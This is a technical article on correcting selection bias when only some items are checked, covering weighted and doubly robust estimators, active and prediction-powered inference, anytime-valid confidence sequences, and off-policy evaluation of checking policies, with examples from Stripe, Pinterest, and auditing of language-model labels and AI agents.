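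$$\tilde\rho = \frac{1-\pi_+}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{1-\pi_+}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7 when there is one feature for every five examples. With two features for every five examples, no finite weight equalizes the error rates. The formula assumes normally distributed features, but in tests on photographs, the best weight also grew as training examples became scarcer.

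The weights in this formula correct for rare classes instead of selection, so an operator shouldn't use $1/e$ in it. The ratio of features to checks, $\delta$, is still a useful warning. With 4,096 last-layer features and 1,400 checks, $\delta$ is almost 3 and the layer can normally fit every check perfectly, which is when the effect of the weights fades. With 256 features, $\delta$ is 0.18.

Recent work on weighting for large language models mostly has a different purpose. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that giving more weight to difficult or valuable examples speeds up training and improves final performance. *DataFlex* (2026), which describes a framework for choosing and weighting training data, reports similar benefits for a method it cites that gives more weight to examples with higher loss. So weights can affect the training of large models, and Byrd and Lipton's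 result shouldn't be read as a general law. But these methods don't support the use of selection weights. If a controller already checks difficult items too often, inverse-propensity weights would reduce the influence of those items, while these methods would increase it.

### Weight the evaluation, then test the training

Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting when evaluating a model, and weighting in training mainly when there is little risk of overfitting. The advice about evaluation is sound because a finished model no longer adapts to the items that test it, so overfitting can't offset the selection bias. Weighting also need not make the estimate noisier. In the running example, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for the raw error rate of 22.9% and 0.9 for the weighted estimate of 10%, because the controller checked the groups with more errors more often.

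The weighted evaluation assumes that the probabilities are correct and above zero, that enough rarely selected items are checked, and that no test item was used to train the model. Engineers can meet the last condition by setting aside a random share of the checks for testing, say 30%. An item's probability of being in the test set is then $0.3e$, and the 0.3 cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights.

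The advice about training assumes that engineers know whether their model is too simple or likely to overfit, and that they care about average loss over the population. It also doesn't cover selection based on information the model lacks, where even a flexible model may need weights. Instead of relying on theory, engineers can train one model with weights and one without, then compare their weighted losses on the checks they set aside. They can use the same comparison to choose when to stop training or how strongly to penalize large parameters. Both choices affect how much the weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton had asked for a principled way to make them.

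The comparison may need a lot of data. For the two straight lines at the start of this section, the difference in weighted squared error takes about 1,800 checks outside the training set to reach twice its standard error. Only about 90 of those checks would be of short answers, but they contribute nearly all of the noise, because each short answer has a selection probability of 0.05 and therefore a weight of 20.

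## Can the model's own predictions make the corrected estimate more precise?

Inverse-propensity weighting uses outcomes only from checked items, but the reliability model also has predictions for the unchecked ones. The doubly robust estimator averages the model's predictions over all items, then corrects that average using the model's weighted errors on checked items. With logged checking probabilities, the estimate is centred on the truth however bad the model is. A good model makes the estimate more precise, but not always by much.

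### The doubly robust estimator

Write $m_i$ for the model's prediction for item $i$. The estimator is

$$\hat\mu_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{A_i}{e_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right].$$

The difference $Y_i - m_i$ is the residual. Suppose the model in the running example predicts error rates of 25% for risky items and 2% for safe ones, when the true rates are 30% and 5%.

| Group | Errors predicted, all items | Errors found in checks | Errors predicted in checks | Weighted residuals | Estimated errors |
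|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 300 | 250 | 50/0.5 = 100 | 600 |
| Safe | 160 | 20 | 8 | 12/0.05 = 240 | 400 |
| All | 660 | 320 | 258 | 340 | 1,000 |

The predictions alone would give an error rate of 6.6%. The weighted residuals add 340 errors and restore the correct 10%.

This works for any $m_i$ fixed before the draw. As before, $H_i$ is everything the controller knew when it decided about the item, and $A_i/e_i$ averages one whether or not the item is wrong. So

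$$E\left[m_i + \frac{A_i}{e_i}(Y_i - m_i)\,\middle|\,H_i, Y_i\right] = m_i + (Y_i - m_i) = Y_i.$$

The prediction cancels out. Skalnes and Oberst note that researchers in three fields developed this idea separately, as the generalized difference estimator in survey statistics, augmented inverse-probability weighting in causal inference, and prediction-powered inference in machine learning.

The estimator is called "doubly" robust because a correct model can also make up for wrong probabilities. Suppose the log wrongly records a probability of 0.1 for safe items instead of 0.05. Weighting alone then estimates only 200 errors in the safe group and an overall error rate of 8%. With predictions of 25% and 2%, the doubly robust estimate is 8.8%. With the correct predictions of 30% and 5%, the estimate is 10%, because the residuals average zero and their weights don't matter.

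But this protection requires the model to have all the information that affected selection. In the warning example, inspectors found 106.4 errors in 400 safe-looking items, while a correct predicted error rate of 5% gives only 20. Dividing the other 86.4 errors by the reconstructed probability of 0.05 gives 1,728. Adding these to the 400 errors the model correctly predicts for the whole group gives an estimate of 2,128, the same as weighting gave without a model.

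### Keeping the model away from the checks that correct it

The derivation fails if the model has already trained on the result it is supposed to predict. For example, suppose a neural network memorizes all 1,400 checks and predicts the raw error rate of 22.9% for everything else. Every residual is zero, so the correction is also zero and the estimate is 22.9%. The usual standard error, which is calculated from the residuals, would be zero too.

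One solution, called cross-fitting, is to split the items at random into two halves, train a model on each half's checks, and use it to predict the other half. This uses every check for both training and correction, but no model predicts an item it was trained on. Cross-fitting works if the selection probabilities stay fixed throughout. If the controller retrains along the way, an item's result can affect which items are checked later, so a model trained on those later checks may indirectly depend on that result.

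A system that retrains can instead use the previous version of its model. The prediction the controller used for an item came only from earlier checks, so it was fixed before the draw. The log should therefore store $m_i$ next to $e_i$. This approach doesn't require setting any data aside. Kluger and Bates (2026) point out in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* that learning a sampling rule on a separate pilot sample and then discarding that sample wastes information.

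### How much a good model helps and a bad one hurts

With independent draws, the estimated number of errors has variance

$$\sum_i (Y_i - m_i)^2\,\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

This is the variance of the weighted estimate with the residual in place of the outcome. In the running example, predictions of 25% and 2% lower the standard error of the error rate from 0.91 percentage points to 0.88. Predictions of exactly 30% and 5% would lower it to 0.87.

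The improvement is small because errors in safe items cause most of the noise, and the model's predictions don't identify which safe items are wrong. Predicting a 5% chance of error for each safe item is right on average but far too low for the 400 that are errors. To halve the standard error, a model would have to cut the weighted sum of squared residuals by three-quarters.

Predictions help much more when the operator estimates the share of items that are right. Weighting alone gave that estimate a standard error of 3.8 points. The doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.88 points, the same as for the error rate, because the doubly robust estimates of the two shares always add up to 100%.

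A bad model can make the estimate noisier than having no model. For a group with error rate $p$ and a single prediction $m$, the average squared residual is

$$p(1-m)^2 + (1-p)m^2 = p - 2pm + m^2.$$

Without predictions it is $p$. A prediction between zero and twice the true rate therefore reduces the variance, and a higher one increases it. For safe items, any prediction below 10% reduces the variance.

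Uncorrected selection bias can easily push a prediction past that limit. In the warning example, unweighted retraining on selected checks led the model to predict 26.6% for safe-looking items. Using that prediction, along with 30% for risky items, would raise the corrected estimate's standard error from 1.23 points to 2.40, although the estimate would still be centred on 10%. Using the 5% prediction from weighted training instead would leave the standard error almost unchanged at 1.24.

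### Prediction-powered and active inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for researchers who have many machine predictions and few human labels. In its basic form, the labels come from a random sample, and the estimate is the average prediction plus the average residual in that sample. This is the doubly robust estimator with the same $e$ for every item.

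Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès extended this to unequal probabilities in 2024 and called the result active statistical inference. Their method checks an item more often when the model is uncertain about it, so, like active learning, it gives low priority to items that are almost certainly wrong. (A later section derives the best probabilities for estimating the error rate and for catching errors.)

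Both methods let the operator adjust how much the predictions count. Multiplying every prediction by zero gives the ordinary weighted estimate, and multiplying by one gives the formula above. PPI++, an extension of prediction-powered inference, chooses the multiplier from the data. Also adding a constant can correct the biased model's predictions in the warning example. The best multiplier and constant would lower the estimate's standard error from 2.40 points to 1.21. But an operator would struggle to estimate them, because inspectors find an average of only 1.4 errors among items without warnings.

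### When uncertainty scores mislead

Active inference works badly when the model is confident but wrong about an item. The item then has a small selection probability and a large residual, the combination that increases the variance most. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this in a Pew survey about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging. When they trained the predictor on a small dataset, active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling.

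They remedy this by choosing probabilities between those the two rules give. At the halfway point of what they call the geometric path, each item's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two rules, rescaled to keep the budget the same. The results below are for the running example, with predictions of 25% and 2%.

| Checking rule | $e$, risky | $e$, safe | Standard error, weights only | Standard error, doubly robust | Errors found |
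|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 320 |
| Halfway | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 225 |
| Uniform | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 140 |

The halfway rule gives a more precise estimate than either of the others, but it finds about 95 fewer errors than the original rule.

Li and colleagues use an initial batch of labels to choose the point on the path. They estimate the model's squared errors, assume those estimates could be wrong by up to a set amount, and pick the point with the lowest worst-case variance. They tested this on the Pew survey, on census data and on three text-labelling tasks where a language model had stated its confidence. Their method was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and sometimes better than both. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and they acknowledge that a poorly chosen allowance for error can put the sampling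 rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

Skalnes and Oberst tested how much a bad predictor can increase the error. They shifted a predictor of survey answers so that it put average approval of Donald Trump at 65%, when the true figure was 30%, and used it both to choose respondents and to correct the estimate. The typical error was 86% higher than with a simple random sample, whereas with the original predictor it was 10% lower. The same shift applied to approval of Biden overstated the average by only 35%, and unequal sampling still reduced the error by 11% in that case.

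Those figures come from designs with a fixed number of checks. Compared with independent draws, fixing the number reduced the typical error by 13% to 16% when the predictor was shifted, but made no significant difference with the original predictor. If a model predicts too high or too low on average, each extra check moves the estimate in the same direction, so a random number of checks adds noise. This doesn't happen when the model's residuals average about zero and are unrelated to selection. Skalnes and Oberst suggest sampling randomly when a predictor is heavily biased, or using a separate model to choose the items.

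Other evidence suggests that uncertainty scores may add little even when they do no harm. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, re-examined the sequential version of active inference, where the model retrains as labels arrive. That method mixes uncertainty-based and uniform sampling probabilities, in equal parts by default. When they reran its code on the Pew survey, purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default mixture.

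They then tested a rule that ignores the current item's features and quickly settles at a constant probability. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, its intervals were about as narrow as the default mixture's, and slightly narrower on two. Both beat uniform sampling with a model that never retrained. Since the constant rule is also nearly uniform, its advantage probably came from better predictions rather than better choices of what to label. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that their rule approaches the highest probability the budget allows. But this result applies only to rules that treat every new item alike, for which more checks always mean less variance. A rule that uses an item's features could still do better.

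Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. They simulated 10,000 items scored by three language-model judges, and about a fifth of the items also received human labels. Of all the items, a fifth had human labels that were much less predictable than the rest. They compared several ways of choosing which items to label, using the same method of inference each time. Choosing items by the judges' own uncertainty was about as good as choosing at random, and choosing by disagreement between judges was clearly worse. A rule that learned from past labels which items were unpredictable needed 10.4% fewer labels than random choice.

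In the same simulation, most of the improvement came from adding predictions, and less came from choosing which items to label. By the standard formula, 2,000 random labels with no predictions would give a 95% interval about 0.044 wide. When each method calculated a single 95% interval at the end, the average width was 0.037 for prediction-powered inference with random labelling and 0.034 for Gao and colleagues' full method.

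### Drawing from a pool

Operators who have a fixed pool of items can combine predictions with the pool-based weights of the previous section, as *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, 2026) does. The method averages the rounds with LURE weights and lets the operator tune how much the predictions count. According to *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the experiments in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* use one fixed model to adjust the estimate and another, which may be retrained, to choose items.

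Wu and colleagues update the predictions used for both purposes by retraining. Before each draw, they add up the results for the items already checked and the current predictions for all the others. After the draw, they add the new item's residual divided by its probability of being drawn. Dividing this total by the pool size gives an unbiased estimate for each round, and the final estimate is the plain average over rounds. On eight datasets, this method was more efficient than sequential active inference in the vast majority of settings. Compared with simpler methods such as uniform sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

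### A policy that learns from its own checks

In most of these methods, past results determine the current predictions and selection probabilities. As with plain weighting, this doesn't bias the corrected estimate, provided the controller fixes $m_i$ and $e_i$ before the draw. After a run of clean results, a group gets fewer checks, but each has a larger weight, which removes the downward bias of the group's raw average.

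The running total of the estimate's errors is a martingale, meaning that the next error averages zero whatever has happened so far. This makes the estimate unbiased even if the policy keeps changing.

The weights need more care if the controller can return to items it passed over. Suppose an item has a selection probability of 0.05 in a first wave and, if inspectors didn't check it then, 0.2 in a second. The overall chance of a check is 0.24, but 1/0.24 isn't a safe weight, because the 0.2 depends partly on results from the first wave. Kluger and Bates calculate a weight for each wave and average them, in proportions fixed beforehand. A check in the first wave has weight $1/0.05 = 20$, and a check in the second has weight $1/(0.95 \times 0.2) = 5.26$. With equal proportions these become 10 and 2.63, and the item's expected weight is $0.05 \times 10 + 0.19 \times 2.63 = 1$.

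### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. Suppose a group has an error rate of 10% and inspectors check the first ten items. If they find any errors, the controller checks each of the next 1,000 items with probability 0.5. If they find none, which happens 35% of the time, it checks each with probability 0.001.

In the second case, the next 1,000 items contain about 100 errors, and inspectors have a 90% chance of finding none of them. If they find none, the weighted estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero. In nearly all the other runs, they find one error, which counts as 1,000 errors. The estimate still averages 10% over many runs, but the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 65% of the time.

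The standard interval assumes the estimate is approximately normally distributed. For a martingale, this holds if no single term dominates and the total variance settles at the same value in every run. Here, the variance depends on luck in the first ten checks. An exploration floor limits the weights, which is why Kluger and Bates assume that selection probabilities never fall below a fixed minimum. But a floor doesn't guarantee that a tiny sample is informative, and this example could still occur with a floor of 0.001.

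Vitor Hadad and colleagues proposed variance-stabilizing weights for this problem in 2021. They take a weighted average of the corrected terms, with smaller weights for rounds in which the selection probability was small. In the simplest version, the weight is $h_t = \sqrt{e_t}$. The variance of a corrected term is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t \times \text{term}_t) \propto e_t \times \frac{1}{e_t} = 1.$$

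With these weights, each round contributes about the same amount of noise, whatever the policy did earlier. The weighted errors still average to zero because the weights are fixed before each draw. A check with a selection probability of 0.05 has a total weight of $\sqrt{0.05}/0.05 \approx 4.5$ instead of 20. The method still requires the selection probabilities to fall slowly enough that new checks keep arriving.

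These weights are meant for rounds that all estimate the same quantity. If the error rate changes over time, they shift the average towards periods with more checking. They also can't be applied item by item across groups with different error rates. In the running example, that would give safe items less weight than risky ones and produce an estimated error rate of 16%. An operator can use the weights within each group and then combine the groups' estimates in proportion to their sizes.

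### Intervals that allow for stopping at any time

A second problem arises when an operator watches the interval as checks come in and stops checking once it looks narrow enough. A 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if it is computed once, at a time chosen in advance. If the operator looks at ten equally spaced times, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%.

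A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler for each candidate error rate $\mu$. The gambler starts with one dollar, and each item multiplies the money by

$$1 + \beta\left(m_i + \frac{A_i}{e_i}(Y_i - m_i) - \mu\right),$$

where the stake $\beta$ is chosen in advance and is small enough to keep the money positive.

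For the safe items, with $m_i = 0.02$, $e_i = 0.05$, $\mu = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.02$, an unchecked item multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9994, a checked item that is right by 0.991, and a checked item that is wrong by 1.39. If the true error rate is 5%, these average exactly one, so the game is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that someone playing a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. The confidence sequence therefore excludes a candidate as soon as its gambler has 20 dollars. If the true rate were 10%, excluding 5% would typically take about 4,300 items, about 216 of them checked.

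The exploration floor matters here too. Without it, a single residual could be arbitrarily large, and no stake would be safe.

### Adaptive auditing of language-model labels

Gao and colleagues apply this approach to human checks of labels from language models. Their procedure goes through a stream of items:

1. Three inexpensive language models judge every item.
2. People label items at a constant rate until there are at least 30 labels. During this period, $m$ is fixed at one half.
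3. After that, a model trained on past labels, with inverse-propensity weights, predicts the human label and how variable it is. The controller uses the variability to set the selection probability, subject to a floor and a long-run budget.
4. The controller makes the draw, and a person labels the item if it is selected.
5. The system updates its gamblers and the interval. It stops when the interval is narrow enough.

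Each gambler divides the money between several stakes instead of using just one. The system also uses past data to choose a multiplier and a constant for the predictions, so a judge that always scores too high doesn't necessarily make the interval wider. None of this requires the judges to be accurate. In simulations, the sequence kept its stated coverage when all three judges were biased in the same direction, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items.

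Gao and colleagues then used three existing datasets with human labels. The strongest competitor on each was Li and colleagues' robust sampling, with betting intervals added. The table gives the average number of human labels needed for an interval 0.10 wide.

| Dataset | Quantity estimated | True value | Gao and colleagues | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often a language model agrees with people's preferences | 0.62 | about 870 | about 1,100 |
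| AllSides | Average political leaning of articles, from 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.52 | 483 | 566 |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines containing misinformation | 0.55 | 616 | 742 |

All the methods kept their coverage above 95%. The savings were larger for narrower intervals, reaching 23% on AllSides at a width of 0.06.

Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. For Chatbot Arena, the standard formula gives an interval 0.10 wide from a simple random sample of about 360 labels, without a model, if the operator fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result only once. An operator who reports an error rate every quarter may therefore be better off with an ordinary interval, while one who monitors a live system needs the confidence sequence.

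The true values in these tests were also all near one half. When only 5% of items are wrong, the operator usually needs a much narrower interval, and each error found in an item that was unlikely to be selected can change the estimate a lot. Gao and colleagues drew their streams at random from fixed datasets, so the quantity being estimated stayed constant, as their guarantee assumes. They leave drifting populations and incorrect human labels to future work.

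## Can old logs show how a different checking policy would have performed?

In the running example, the old policy checks risky items with probability 0.5 and safe ones with probability 0.05. Suppose the operator is considering a new policy with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.10, which would also make 1,400 checks. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform, so the operator could compare the two without running the new one. This works if the log contains the old selection probabilities and the old policy gave every item the new policy might check some chance of being checked.

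### The standard estimator

Off-policy evaluation usually deals with a system that chooses an action and then records the reward. Netflix, for example, chooses one of several multimedia assets to show a member and records whether the member presses play, but it can't observe what the member would have done with a different asset. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), the company uses a randomized policy for a small share of its traffic and logs the exact probability of each choice.

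Write $a_i$ for the logged action, $r_i$ for its reward, $\pi_0$ for the old policy's action probabilities and $\pi$ for the new policy's. The standard estimate of the new policy's average reward is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid X_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid X_i)}.$$

If the new policy would take the logged action twice as often as the old one, the reward counts double.

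A checking policy either checks or skips each item, and the natural loss is one for every missed error. A skipped safe item would have a weight of 0.90/0.95, but the loss to be weighted is unknown because nobody found out whether the item was wrong. The loss is known only for checked items, where it is always zero because the check catches any error.

### What a check reveals about a skip

A check reveals an error without changing it, so we can also use checked items to work out which errors the controller would have missed by skipping them. This is harder in medicine, since giving a patient one drug doesn't show how they would have responded to another. Ulichney and Coston treat selective labels as a special case of missing data, which fits here because each item has a single outcome that is either in the log or missing from it.

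If the new policy checks item $i$ with probability $p_i$, it misses an error there with probability $1-p_i$. Its expected number of missed errors is $\sum_i (1-p_i)Y_i$. Since $A_i/e_i$ averages one, an unbiased estimate is

$$\hat M(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(1-p_i)\,A_i Y_i}{e_i}.$$

| Group | Errors found under the old policy | $e$ | $p$ | Weight, $(1-p)/e$ | Estimated errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
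| Risky | 300 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 420 |
| Safe | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18 | 360 |
| All | 320 | | | | 780 |

The new policy would miss 780 errors, against 680 under the old one. But the figure of 360 comes from 20 found errors, each counted 18 times. If inspectors had happened to find 15, it would have been 270. The standard error of the total is about 80, and the same formula gives about 84 for the old policy's 680. The two 95% intervals overlap so much that the operator might conclude the log can't show which policy misses fewer errors.

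It can, if the operator estimates the difference directly. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

$$\hat M(p) - \hat M(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(e_i-p_i)\,A_i Y_i}{e_i}.$$

Each error found in a risky item now counts 0.4 and each found in a safe item counts −1, so the difference is 120 − 20 = 100 errors, with a standard error of 6.6. The comparison is much more precise because the total number of errors, for which the log gives a poor estimate, cancels out. If the checks had found 15 errors in safe items instead of 20, the difference would have been 105.

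To use the estimator, the operator has to compute $p_i$ from the information available when the item arrived, and $p$ has to be a fixed rule. A policy that retrains along the way would have collected different results and trained different models, so the operator can't replay it from one log. Unfinished checks can distort this estimate as well as the error rate. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimates of a policy's value can be biased when results are missing for reasons related to the outcome.

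### Testing thresholds at Stripe and Pinterest

Stripe, a payments company, has the same problem with fraud, because it never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. In the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that Stripe randomly lets through a few payments it would normally block, and logs the probability of letting each one through so that it can weight their outcomes.

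His small example has four payments whose outcomes are known. A legitimate payment scoring 10 and a fraudulent payment scoring 45 each have weight 1, because Stripe always allows scores below 50. A legitimate payment scoring between 50 and 62 has weight 4, and a fraudulent one scoring 65 has weight 5. Blocking everything above 50 would catch 5 of the 6 units of fraud and block 4 units of legitimate payments. Raising the threshold to 62 would catch the same fraud and block no legitimate payments. A company can use a log like this to evaluate any number of candidate policies, whereas an A/B test compares only the policies it runs.

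Stripe's first attempt to monitor its model this way produced unstable estimates. A payment with the highest score might have a release probability of one in 10,000, which would give it a weight of 10,000 if released. The estimates shifted whenever a single payment with that weight entered or left the 90-day window. Manapat also warns that payments aren't independent, since a fraudster whose card is declined will probably try again, so he recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session together.

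At Pinterest, Gao and colleagues use the missed-error estimator to compare thresholds for passing content without review. A hard threshold has $p = 0$ below it and $p = 1$ above it, so only the errors found below it count as missed. Dividing their total weight by the weight of all the errors found gives the miss rate. (Pinterest also clips extreme weights.)

Gao and colleagues used these estimates to identify a bad retraining method before it went live. When they retrained the model on a random sample of past items, the lower-scoring half of the final month's content contained about 16% of the low-quality items. When they retrained it on items the previous model had got wrong, that half contained 72%. A random ranking would put 50% there, so the second method produced a ranking worse than random. They attribute this to overfitting on the distorted labels that selective review produces.

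### Items the old policy never checked

The missed-error estimator requires $e_i > 0$ wherever $p_i < 1$. If the old policy never checked safe items, the log contains no errors from them, and the estimate for the new policy would be 420 missed errors. The true number could be anywhere from 420 to 7,620, because any number of the 8,000 safe items could be wrong and the new policy would skip 90% of them. Logging a million more items under the same policy wouldn't narrow this range as a share of all items.

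The difference between the two policies can be estimated under a weaker condition, that $e_i > 0$ wherever $p_i > 0$, so a group that neither policy ever checks doesn't matter. But here the new policy does check safe items. It would catch more errors than the old one only if more than 15% of them were wrong, which the log can't show.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) addresses this problem for conferences that assign papers to reviewers partly at random. If the new policy might make an assignment that the old one could never have made, the only options, according to the paper, are to fill in the outcome with a model or to put bounds on it. Assuming that safe items are wrong no more often than risky ones, so at most 30% of the time, would lower the upper bound on missed errors from 7,620 to 2,580, but this large reduction would come entirely from the assumption.

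Coverage gaps are harder to see in the logs of AI agents, whose actions affect which situations they meet next. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call them audit blind spots: combinations of situation and action that the new policy often visits but the old one rarely did. They propose filling the gaps with a limited number of probes, which are extra trials run for the audit. Let $d$ be the share of time the new policy spends on each combination, and $q$ the share of the logs and probes together. They choose probes to minimize

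$$\Psi(q) = \sum \frac{d^2}{q},$$

which equals 1 when the data match the new policy exactly and grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero for any combination the new policy visits. With a fixed set of probes and accurate enough estimates of $d$ and $q$, the mean squared error is at most a constant times $\Psi/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials.

For example, suppose the new policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the logs. Then $\Psi = 0.2^2/0.01 + 0.8^2/0.99 \approx 4.6$. If probes make up a tenth of the combined data and all of them go to that situation, its share rises to 10.9% and $\Psi$ falls to about 1.1. Using the same budget for more ordinary logs would leave $\Psi$ at 4.6. Real probes are less efficient because an agent has to take actions to reach a situation, and the method accounts for this. In two simulated environments and a study based on driving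 logs from Waymo, the method gave more accurate estimates than the logs alone or other probe designs. None of these tests involved inspectors. Agents also create a problem for the missed-error estimator. If an inspector corrects an agent halfway through a task, the later steps change, so the log no longer shows what would have happened in those steps without the check.

### Adding the model's predictions

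Another way to evaluate a new policy is to predict its result with a model, which the literature calls the direct method. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that such a model is fitted without knowledge of the new policy, so it may be accurate in the wrong places. They combined it with weighting in a doubly robust estimator. For missed errors, this means multiplying each item's term in the doubly robust sum by $1-p_i$:

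$$\hat M_{DR}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_i)\left[m_i + \frac{A_i}{e_i}(Y_i - m_i)\right].$$

With predictions of 25% for risky items and 2% for safe ones, this again gives 780, and the standard error falls only from about 80 to 79. The benefit is larger with the faulty log from the previous section, which records a probability of 0.1 for safe items instead of 0.05:

| Method | Estimated errors missed | Bias |
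|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 494 | −286 |
| Weights alone | 600 | −180 |
| Doubly robust | 672 | −108 |

Dudík and colleagues show that the doubly robust bias is the average product of two errors, one in the model and one in the probabilities, so the bias is small if either error is small. For safe items, the prediction is 0.03 too low and the relative error in the probability is $1 - 0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, so the product is −0.015. Multiplying this by 8,000 items and by 0.9 gives −108.

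They tested the three methods on nine classification datasets, revealing the loss for only one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimator varied less than weighting alone. The probabilities were known and equal, so the test supports the claim about precision but doesn't show how well the estimator works with a faulty log.

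### Choosing the best of many policies

When someone uses a log to compare many policies and the estimates are noisy, the policy with the fewest estimated misses is often one whose estimate came out low by chance.

Suppose every safe item has a meaningless tag from 1 to 80, such as the last digits of an identifier, and each tag covers 100 items and five errors. The safe-item errors that inspectors find under the old policy have about 18 different tags. A new policy that checks every safe item with one of those 18 tags, and no other safe items, would miss about 310 of the 400 safe-item errors. But every safe-item error in the log has $p = 1$, so the policy appears to miss none. The estimated standard error for safe items is also zero, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

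Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe this kind of failure. When losses are zero or positive, a policy can get a perfect score by avoiding the cases in the log. They recommend rescaling the losses to lie between −1 and 0, which here means rewarding catches instead of penalizing misses. The tag policy then appears to catch all 400 errors, with a standard error of about 90. A policy that spreads the same checks evenly over the safe items appears to catch about 90, with a standard error of about 20. (Both would really catch about 90.)

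They then choose the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\hat R(\pi) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the estimated average loss, $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the variance of the weighted losses and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This favours policies that the log can evaluate precisely, which are usually the ones similar to the old policy. In tests on classification tasks with several labels per example, their method did substantially better than earlier ones.

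But the penalty has to be large enough. In the tag example, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 4.5 for the method to choose the even policy, so the usual allowance of two standard errors would still pick the tag policy. Eighty tags allow an enormous number of policies, and the more policies are compared, the more the best estimate is likely to overstate its policy's performance by chance. The error bound behind the method accounts for this with a term that grows with the complexity of the set of candidates, but in practice Swaminathan and Joachims set $\lambda$ using validation data.

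A simpler safeguard is to score the chosen policy on checks that were not used to choose it. On fresh checks, the tag policy would appear to catch about 90 errors, as would the even policy. Pinterest similarly sets each threshold using one month's data and evaluates it on the next month's.

### Apple tasting

An operator can also let a policy learn while it runs. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied this in *Apple tasting* as a game in which a learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. It can make two kinds of mistake, tasting a bad apple or discarding a good one, but it finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Here, tasting corresponds to checking and a good apple to an item that is wrong, so the two mistakes are checking a correct item and missing an error.

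They showed how to convert a learner that always sees the answer into one that sees it only after tasting. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, summarize the result, if the original learner makes at most $M_+$ wasted checks and $M_-$ missed errors, the converted one makes on average at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

mistakes over $T$ items. One way to see where the square root comes from is to suppose that the learner checks a random fraction $q$ of the items it would otherwise skip. This wastes up to $qT$ checks. Each missed error that would have corrected the original learner now happens about $1/q$ times before a check reveals one, for a total of $M_-/q$. The sum $qT + M_-/q$ is smallest when $q = \sqrt{M_-/T}$. With 10,000 items and $M_- = 4$, the learner should check 2% of the items it would skip, at a cost of about 200 wasted checks and 200 missed errors.

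How many extra mistakes the restricted feedback causes depends on the kind of rule to be learned. Suppose exactly one kind of item is always wrong and the others never are. A learner that sees every answer can skip everything until the first error and makes only one mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, a learner that skips everything never sees that error, and Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If instead every kind is wrong except one, the learner can check everything until a check finds no error, so it makes only one mistake even with this feedback. They also prove that when no rule fits the data perfectly, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

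Saketos and colleagues' system for deferring language-model answers to experts has the same kind of feedback, and the experts' verdicts also arrive late when their queue is long. A lucky start could make such a system stop deferring answers at some confidence level, as with the abandoned group described earlier. To prevent this, their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the results so far, not the average. In their experiments, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an expert review a penalty of 0.25, so deferring is worthwhile below 75% accuracy if we ignore the penalty for waiting. By their formula, with 100,000 queries, the algorithm would need 49 correct answers in a row at a confidence level before it stopped deferring, while a rule based on the average could stop after one.

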